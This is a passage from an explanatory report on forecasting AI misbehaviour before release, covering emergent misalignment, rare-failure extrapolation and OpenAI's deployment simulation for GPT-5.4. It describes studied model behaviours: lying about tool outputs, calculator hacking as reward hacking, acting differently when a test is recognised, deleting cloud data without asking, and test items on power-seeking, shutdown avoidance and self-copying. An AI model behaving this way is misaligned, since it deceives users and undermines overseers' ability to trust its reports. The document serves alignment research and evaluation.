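where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Each pair of subjects has its own *α* and *β*, but different models share roughly the same line. With illustrative values of *α* = −0.5 and *β* = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 10% of the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject 6% of the time. At 50% the forecast would be 31%, and at 90% it would be 70%.

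The researchers tested the line as a forecast by fitting it without one of the models and predicting that model's rates. In the median case, the line explained 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, whose slope for medical advice after training on extreme sports was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. A line fitted to the others would have greatly overstated how steeply OLMo-3-7B's unsafe medical advice would increase.

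Mukherjee and colleagues' results are less encouraging about early stopping. Shorter training mostly moved a model down the same line, so it spread less misbehaviour because it had learned less of the intended behaviour. The choice of subject matter may explain the disagreement. Mukherjee and colleagues trained and tested on different kinds of advice, and Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment harder to avoid when the training subject was closer to the test. Updating only the last three layers of the network lowered the slope for unsafe advice but not for sycophancy.

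The method requires test results from earlier models on both subjects, so it cannot forecast behaviour in a situation that nobody has thought to test. It also assumes that models behave in use as they do in tests.

### Forecasts before training

A forecast made before fine-tuning would help developers avoid producing a misaligned model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset will increase a specific kind of misbehaviour by more than harmless training would. They fitted their forecasting method on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets.

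In this method, a language model reads the dataset and rates how consistently it encourages a specific misbehaviour and how strongly it encourages misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the specific misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs and how prone the target model already is to it. The rating for misbehaviour of any kind mattered far more than the rating for the specific one.

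In 80% of comparisons between a case where the misbehaviour emerged and one where it did not, the method gave the first case a higher probability of misbehaviour. Leading language models given only the question and sample data scored between 48% and 65%, where guessing would score 50%.

The misbehaviour emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who always said 22% would have a Brier score of 0.172. The method scored 0.134, a modest improvement. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four pieces of information and combined them itself, it ranked the cases almost as well, at 78.5%, but its Brier score was 0.206. Its probabilities were so badly calibrated that a principal would have got a better Brier score by always forecasting 22%.

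Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model acts in conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from real training data, models usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 the benefit was within the margin of error.

Using weaker models as early indicators also assumes that susceptibility changes smoothly as models develop. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It compared copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Fine-tuning them on the same insecure code made some more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly from earlier to later copies.

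### Looking inside the model

A network's internal activity might show how it will generalise before its behaviour does. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern of activity that was present before fine-tuning and shared by four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the misbehaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

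The size of the effect is harder to forecast. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) approximates training with less compute by averaging the activations that a dataset produces in a model and adding that average back as the model runs. For one hidden preference, this method predicted a rate of 23.2%, but the rate after actual training was 63.4%, so the forecast would have led a principal who could tolerate at most 30% to go ahead.

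An accurate reading of one part of a network can also lead to wrong predictions. A forecaster who inspected the CoinRun critic would have correctly predicted that the agent would ignore the coin, but wrongly predicted that it would stay at the wall. These methods also require access to the model's internals, which a customer of a commercial model usually lacks.

### Asking the model

The easiest way to predict a model's behaviour is to ask the model what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. They measured how often each model misbehaved in different situations and correlated those rates with several kinds of prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour.

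| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
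| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' predictions seem to reflect some knowledge of how AI systems behave, but little knowledge of how the models themselves behave. Their predictions of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier, more favourable results, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it more accurately than other models trained to do so. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training improves self-prediction only narrowly and also changes the behaviour, so the model's answers partly describe how it behaved before that training.

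The last row of the table suggests that a principal should look up how similar models have behaved before asking the model itself. This approach fails where models differ most. On one test of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow, other models' behaviour had a correlation of −0.09 with that of the model in question, so for that kind of work the principal has to test the particular agent.

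### Would wider training data solve the problem?

A sceptic could reply that all these failures come from narrow training, and that developers can prevent them with more varied data. CoinRun supports this, since varying the coin's position in 2% of levels made a large difference. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training fixed the problem in CoinRun, and that longer training runs fixed it for the agent with the shields.

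The original CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 different levels, which varied in almost everything except the one feature that mattered, the coin's position. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout any training. They imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in its training. It learned to book restaurants for its user's meetings, and it keeps booking them during the pandemic, when the user would prefer video calls.

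Language models are a harder test of the reply because their initial training covers an enormous range of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different initial training data. The one that had seen extra material about well-behaved AI misbehaved much less at first, but after fine-tuning on any of three harmful datasets, all four became broadly misaligned and gave comparably extreme answers. In a small artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found that the mix of initial training data had little effect on how far misbehaviour spread from an easy task, though it seemed to matter for a harder one.

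The sceptic is therefore right only about variation in the features that separate the intended goal from alternative goals, not about variety in general. Developers can look for those features by listing what stayed the same throughout training, such as the coin's position, the number of unknowns or the length of a run, and then changing each one in a test. This is feasible for a game or a few thousand fine-tuning examples, but no one could write a complete list for the initial training of a large language model.

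## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A test can include conditions that can cause a failure and still miss it because it is rare. Suppose a developer runs an agent on 1,000 realistic tasks and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The test therefore can't rule out failure rates up to about 0.3%, and at that rate a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

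Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on an event's rate is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without the event. Medical researchers apply the rule to side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask first how thoroughly a trial looked for harm. The same advice applies to AI. If the developer's checks catch only half of all failures, the limit after 1,000 runs with no detected failures is about 0.6%, not 0.3%.

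Testing directly for rare failures soon takes too many runs to be practical. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) note that critical uses may need a model to be right 99.999% of the time. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300,000 runs without a failure. Measuring a failure rate takes even more runs than showing that it is below a limit. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million runs. Developers can count common misbehaviour directly, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 by replaying past conversations, but they have to extrapolate to estimate how often rare failures occur.

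### Using near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that produced a harmless answer might produce a harmful one on another try. The query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single sampled answer shows the behaviour of concern. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. If the behaviour is one particular answer, such as option A in a multiple-choice question, they can read its probability directly from the model.

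The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p* and spreads out very small probabilities. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of queries that score above *ψ*. Jones and colleagues assume that among the highest scores this share follows a straight line on a log scale:

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 test queries, these are the top 1%. The score that one query in *n* exceeds is then

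*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

and converting it back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

Suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1%. A line through these two points gives the last two rows of the table:

| Number of queries | Worst elicitation probability | −log *p* | Score (*ψ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
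| 100 | 0.1% | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds the same amount to the score, which means dividing −log *p* by 1.5. After two such increases, the worst query's *p* rises from 1% to 13%. A developer who assumed that no query would be worse than the worst one in the test would still expect 1%, and one who multiplied the probability by ten at each step would expect 100%.

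A forecast like this can help a developer decide how widely to release a model. If the developer will accept at most a 5% chance of failure on the worst query, the line supports a release of about 10,000 queries. The developer could then refit the line with more data. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a warning during deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in big samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues expect Gumbel behaviour by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training. The analogy is a reason to try the line but doesn't prove that it will fit, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts have been.

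### Worst query, frequency and total risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast several quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some level, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of *n* queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

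These can differ widely for the same model. The table compares two invented deployments of 100,000 queries each.

| | Every query has *p* = 0.001% | One query has *p* = 90%, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 90% |
| Behaviour frequency (above 50%) | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 90% |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 0.9 |

A principal who multiplies the expected number of failures by the loss from each would see little difference between the two deployments. But in the second, a developer can look for the dangerous query and fix the model's response to it. The first has no such query, so the developer would have to make the model safer on all queries or limit the harm one failure can do.

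### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information, which another model had written. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which lack the later training that makes a model an assistant. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then checked the forecast against those queries. They compared their method with what they call the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and extrapolates from it.

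The straight-line forecast had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal method. It was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If those figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. In most of these misses, both the forecast and the true probability were tiny, since the average error was always below two percentage points. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

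The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The straight-line method underestimated 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72%. The log-normal method relies on ordinary queries, which make up most of any test and contain little information about the worst ones.

The experiments on misaligned actions are closer to the problem of delegation. Developers adapt a model to a job, such as sales or medical assistant, with a standing instruction called a system prompt. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, covering 21 fields and 15 tones of voice, and gave them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions. There were 41 on seeking power, 33 on avoiding shutdown and 33 on copying itself or important information elsewhere. In one question, a government agency wants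 help with its decisions, and the power-seeking choice is to write new policies instead of analysing data for existing ones.

Each system prompt counted as a query, and its elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer. The published averages combine all three kinds of action:

| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
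| Worst prompt, all questions | 5 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| Worst prompt, when no test prompt exceeded 50% | 14 percentage points | 18 percentage points |
| Worst prompt, groups of ten questions | 7 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| Share of prompts above 50%, when no test prompt was | a factor of 11 | a factor of about 12,500 |

The second row is more relevant to a release decision than the first. If a test prompt already makes the model choose the misaligned answer most of the time, the developer knows about the problem without a forecast. Where a forecast was needed, the advantage over the log-normal method was much smaller. On single questions, the forecasts underestimated the worst prompt 24% of the time.

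The last row shows a larger advantage, but a factor of 11 is still a large error. If the forecast is that one prompt in 10,000 will cause trouble, the actual rate could be one in 900 or one in 110,000. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets cut the error to a factor of about 3.4, but using 1,000 test prompts instead of 100 made almost no difference. Jones and colleagues warn that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does with open-ended requests.

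The researchers also tested whether the forecasts improved a decision. A tester with a fixed budget wants to find the query most likely to make a model misbehave, and can have a cheap model write many queries or an expensive one write fewer. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Anthropic's public summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports only the 79% figure.

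The Brier score is of little use for events this rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scoring rules for probabilities as low as one in a billion. The rules are designed to reflect the harm from errors in both directions, since an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate can waste investigators' effort.

### When the test contains no sign of the danger

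The forecast can be badly wrong if the worst queries in deployment are of a kind missing from the test. Suppose one query in 5,000 uses an unusual trick that makes the model misbehave 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing no such query. The line fitted to the other queries might then predict a 13% chance of misbehavior on the worst of 100,000 queries, but a deployment of that size would contain about 20 queries with a 90% chance.

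In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found this kind of underestimate with real users' messages. They took messages marked as toxic from a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, it was typically too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, depending on the model, and forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models. This was a harsh test of the method because the forecasts used only 44 test messages, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used.

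Luck also affects the forecast. In the worked case, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 4% if the worst of the 1,000 had come out at 0.5% instead of 1%, and 29% if it had come out at 2%. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Schwarzer and Niekum show that random error tends to make the fitted line too steep, which pushes forecasts upwards when the tail is straight. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that overestimates were more common than underestimates.

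Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model on many sets of tasks so that a line fitted to a small sample predicts the worst case in a large one. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so a typical error shrank about eightfold. It also made the worst leak far less likely.

The training targets the risk score, so a model could lower its score without becoming safer. The score covered only the first token (a word or part of a word) of each reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies and found no leaks, down from 388 before training. Their first attempts on the toxic messages damaged the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. Gentler training left the models working and cut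 the squared error by a factor of about 3.

The forecast also assumes that test queries resemble those the model will receive in deployment. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of query changes, though they note that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. They also did not check forecasts for deployments more than 1,000 times the size of the test. They think the line could extend to billions of queries, but nobody has the data to confirm it.

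Grader errors can also distort the forecast. If a grader fails to recognise one kind of misbehaviour, that kind will be missing from the tail. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, even a perfectly safe query will appear to have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the aggregate risk over 100,000 such queries would appear almost 100%.

### Measuring a very small probability for one query

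Sampling the same query 100 times says little about an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, a standard statistical method for this problem. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model that misbehaves more often, sample from it, and weight each bad answer by

P(answer | original model) / P(answer | unsafe model)

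Suppose the unsafe version misbehaves in 50 of 500 samples, and each bad answer is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated failure rate is then (50/500) × (1/1,000), or one in 10,000. In tests, the method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The unsafe version has to misbehave in every way that the original might. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, the weights on those failures can become very large and make the estimate unreliable. A small sample may also contain none of these failures, which makes the estimate too low.

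*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates failure rates that are too low to measure directly. Two thousand runs of a model typically produced no failures, which is not enough to estimate a rate. The method moves the model back toward its state before fine-tuning, and past it if necessary, until failures are common enough to count. It then extrapolates from these altered models to estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a similar idea, objects that the altered model might use one insult more often while another stays just as rare, so the extrapolation would miss the second insult.

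*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. The method periodically pauses a batch of half-written answers and uses more of the sampling budget to continue those that seem to be heading towards a failure.

All these methods estimate the failure rate for a given query, while Jones and colleagues extrapolate across queries. They suggest that a developer could combine the two approaches, using importance sampling to measure the elicitation probabilities and the straight line to forecast the worst query in deployment. But better measurements would not help with a kind of query that the test left out. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that estimate the chance of a catastrophe without having to find an input that causes one.

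### From single answers to agents

Rare failures matter more when agents run for a long time. If each step of a task has a 0.01% chance of a serious mistake, a 1,000-step task has about a 10% chance of at least one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* is motivated by this problem and notes that if a billion people ran agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen often.

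The forecast assumes that the test situations are a fair sample of those the system will face in use. Agents break this assumption because their situations depend partly on their own earlier actions, whereas a chatbot's questions come from its users. A more persistent agent will run into more locked files and missing logins than its predecessor did, so situations collected from the predecessor's work will underrepresent these obstacles.

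One solution is to treat a whole run as a single query. The starting tasks then come from users again, and the elicitation probability is the share of runs on a task that end in failure. Schwarzer and Niekum did something like this with an agent that had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. They scored each layout by how far the agent's expected reward fell short of the best possible. About 0.15% of layouts contained many traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually had none, while a deployment of 1,920 almost always had at least one. Their training method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14. Training the agent only to earn more reward did about as well, cutting the error by a factor of 15, though correcting the forecasts afterwards with a fitted formula helped their method more.

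They could calculate each score exactly because the grid was simple. Running a coding agent 100 times on each of 1,000 tasks would take more than 11 years if each run took an hour and the runs were done one after another. Even then, a task with no failures in 100 runs could plausibly have a failure rate of up to about 3%, and it would have no usable score. Jones and colleagues had the same difficulty with single answers and had to sample some queries 500 times.

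The formula for aggregate risk also treats failures as independent. Agents that share files or message each other can spread a mistake from one run to another, so a forecast built from separate runs would not show how many agents might fail together.

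## OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour, and what happened after release

OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by testing it on users' past conversations instead of invented questions, a method it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI is the principal here, because it delegates the choice of every reply to the model when it releases it to ChatGPT's users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared such forecasts for three models with the models' behaviour after release in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their main test concerned GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

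### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. The researchers add any new kind to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count the replies that the graders flag. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
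5. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

If the graders flag 12 of 100,000 regenerated replies for harassment, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. The method stops after one reply because simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement in early trials.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. They checked the forecasts against about 700,000 of these, which were with GPT-5.4. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, conversations with an attached file, and traffic from OpenAI staff, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the coding agent Codex, and outside software that calls the models directly. The main results therefore apply to ordinary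 chat.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. Eight were forms of misalignment, mostly ways of deceiving the user, such as inventing a tool's output. The last was any statement in the model's reasoning that it was being tested. An earlier model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

The team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The new forecasts were blind, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, but they came too late to inform OpenAI's decision on whether to release the model.

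### Which way the rates moved

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses these in its system cards and launch decisions. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

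Three of the prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content. None of the models had failed on those prompts, so the test couldn't predict the direction of the change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven times. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The simulation was right in all four and the prompts in two. The researchers made the other nine forecasts in retrospect. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right about 84% of changes this large.

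A developer deciding on a release can see which changes the simulation predicts, but not yet which rates will actually change a lot. Based on the published figures, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of those 12.

### Forecasting the rates themselves

Across 20 categories and three models, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so reusing an earlier model's rates also gives a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

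The team's main preregistered test was whether the simulation would beat that assumption of no change. It did not. The test scored each forecast by

−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the forecast rate and *q* is the share of real replies that the graders flagged. Lower is better. The researchers took the difference between the two forecasts' scores in each category, then calculated how often the average would favour the simulation at least as much if the sign of every difference were random. The answer was 66% of the time (*p* = 0.66 in the statistical sense), so the result gives no support to the claim that the simulation was better.

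The first forecasts had also failed this test, at 0.64. The blind April forecasts came closer to passing, at 0.20, but partly because of a copying error. The team had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was.

The table gives some of the final figures, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
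|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Mentioning a test in its reasoning | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. This prediction was off by a factor of 2.5, which counted against the simulation more than its far larger error on calculator hacking, because the score gives more weight to common behaviours.

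The simulation's forecast was closer to the real rate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where that rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and that a fixed bias in the simulation reduced its accuracy most in those.

Developers most need to foresee large changes, but looking only at the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, because it must be wrong by at least that much in each one. A developer could know before release which categories the simulation predicted would change that much from GPT-5.2's real rate. There were eight, and the simulation's forecast was more accurate than the no-change forecast in four of them.

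The simulation did better against rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts, beating them in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). The researchers had corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not count this as a confirmed prediction.

OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports the simulation's advantage on large changes and its median error of 1.5 times, but leaves out the failed test. An independent news report, The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, does the same. For GPT-5.4, the no-change forecast also had a median error of about 1.5 times.

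### Calculator hacking

The simulation's largest error concerned a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaved as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues class this as a form of reward hacking. According to OpenAI, it was the most common misaligned behaviour it measured in these models.

Nobody had thought to test for calculator hacking before it appeared, which is the reason for the audit in step three. When the researchers later ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT over these releases, and it was common enough to be fairly easy to find.

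The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers concluded that any new kind occurred in at most about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

Once calculator hacking was on the list, OpenAI still had to forecast how common it would be. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, which is 21 times the forecast. The no-change forecast of 11 was much closer, but either forecast would have led to the wrong decision if a developer were willing to accept at most 20 per 100,000, because both were below that limit and the real rate was above it.

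### Where the errors came from

A simulation can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the test environment differs from the real service. After release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running a second simulation, using GPT-5.4's own real conversations. Any gap between this second simulation and GPT-5.4's real rate comes from the environment, because the conversations are the same. The gap between the two simulations comes from the change in conversations.

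Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, and the simulated rate is 20 on GPT-5.4's own conversations and 30 on GPT-5.2's. The simulated environment halves the rate, and using the older conversations raises it by half. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 30 makes both parts of the simulation look more accurate than they are.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they didn't generate the replies with the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce, since a web search may return something different a month later.

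The conversations also changed while a single model was in use. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during those months. Williams and colleagues had sampled from a long period to get a broad range of conversations, but they now think the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts.

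### Telling a test from real use

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the forecast too optimistic. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. A separate instance of the model classified each conversation as real use or a test. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how people oversee it.

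| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Standard evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The detector could usually identify a standard evaluation by its format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

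These results are good evidence that the simulated chats contain no obvious signs of a test, but they don't rule out subtler differences that a more capable model might notice. Reasoning about tests was slightly less common in simulation than in real use. A reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which presumably happens less often in the simulated chats.

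### Coding agents with simulated tools

A coding agent's next step depends on what its last command returned. Letting an unreleased model run commands on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had another model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff.

The model simulating the tools could consult the original session, where the same command might already have a recorded result. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was shown the real ending of each session and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. When the simulating model had none of these aids, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of them, that rose to 49.5%, almost exactly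 the 50% expected from guessing.

A simulation can fool a judge and still produce the wrong rates of misaligned behaviour, so the researchers also checked the rates more directly. They simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, and the simulated rates were close to the real ones.

OpenAI has since used the method to forecast how two newer models would behave as coding agents for its staff. The simulation described in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would do seriously unwanted things, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored Sol's actual use inside the company, it found increases of similar size. OpenAI considered the absolute rate low and released Sol, but advised users to supervise its coding work, particularly on long jobs.

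The forecast for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was more favourable. On 54,218 simulated tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Because the original sessions came from a mixture of models, their lower rate may reflect differences between models rather than an unrealistic simulation. OpenAI considers it more informative that a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. It also reports almost identical rates of metagaming in simulation and real use. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, though this excludes only awareness that a model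 puts into words.

### Public conversations as a substitute

OpenAI's conversations are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat its main test. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

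Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44 for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at about its real rate when tested on WildChat, although the conversations were at least a year and a half older than the model.

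Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error on misalignment rose from 2.5 times to 3.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error grew most for concealed uncertainty, becoming about three times as large.

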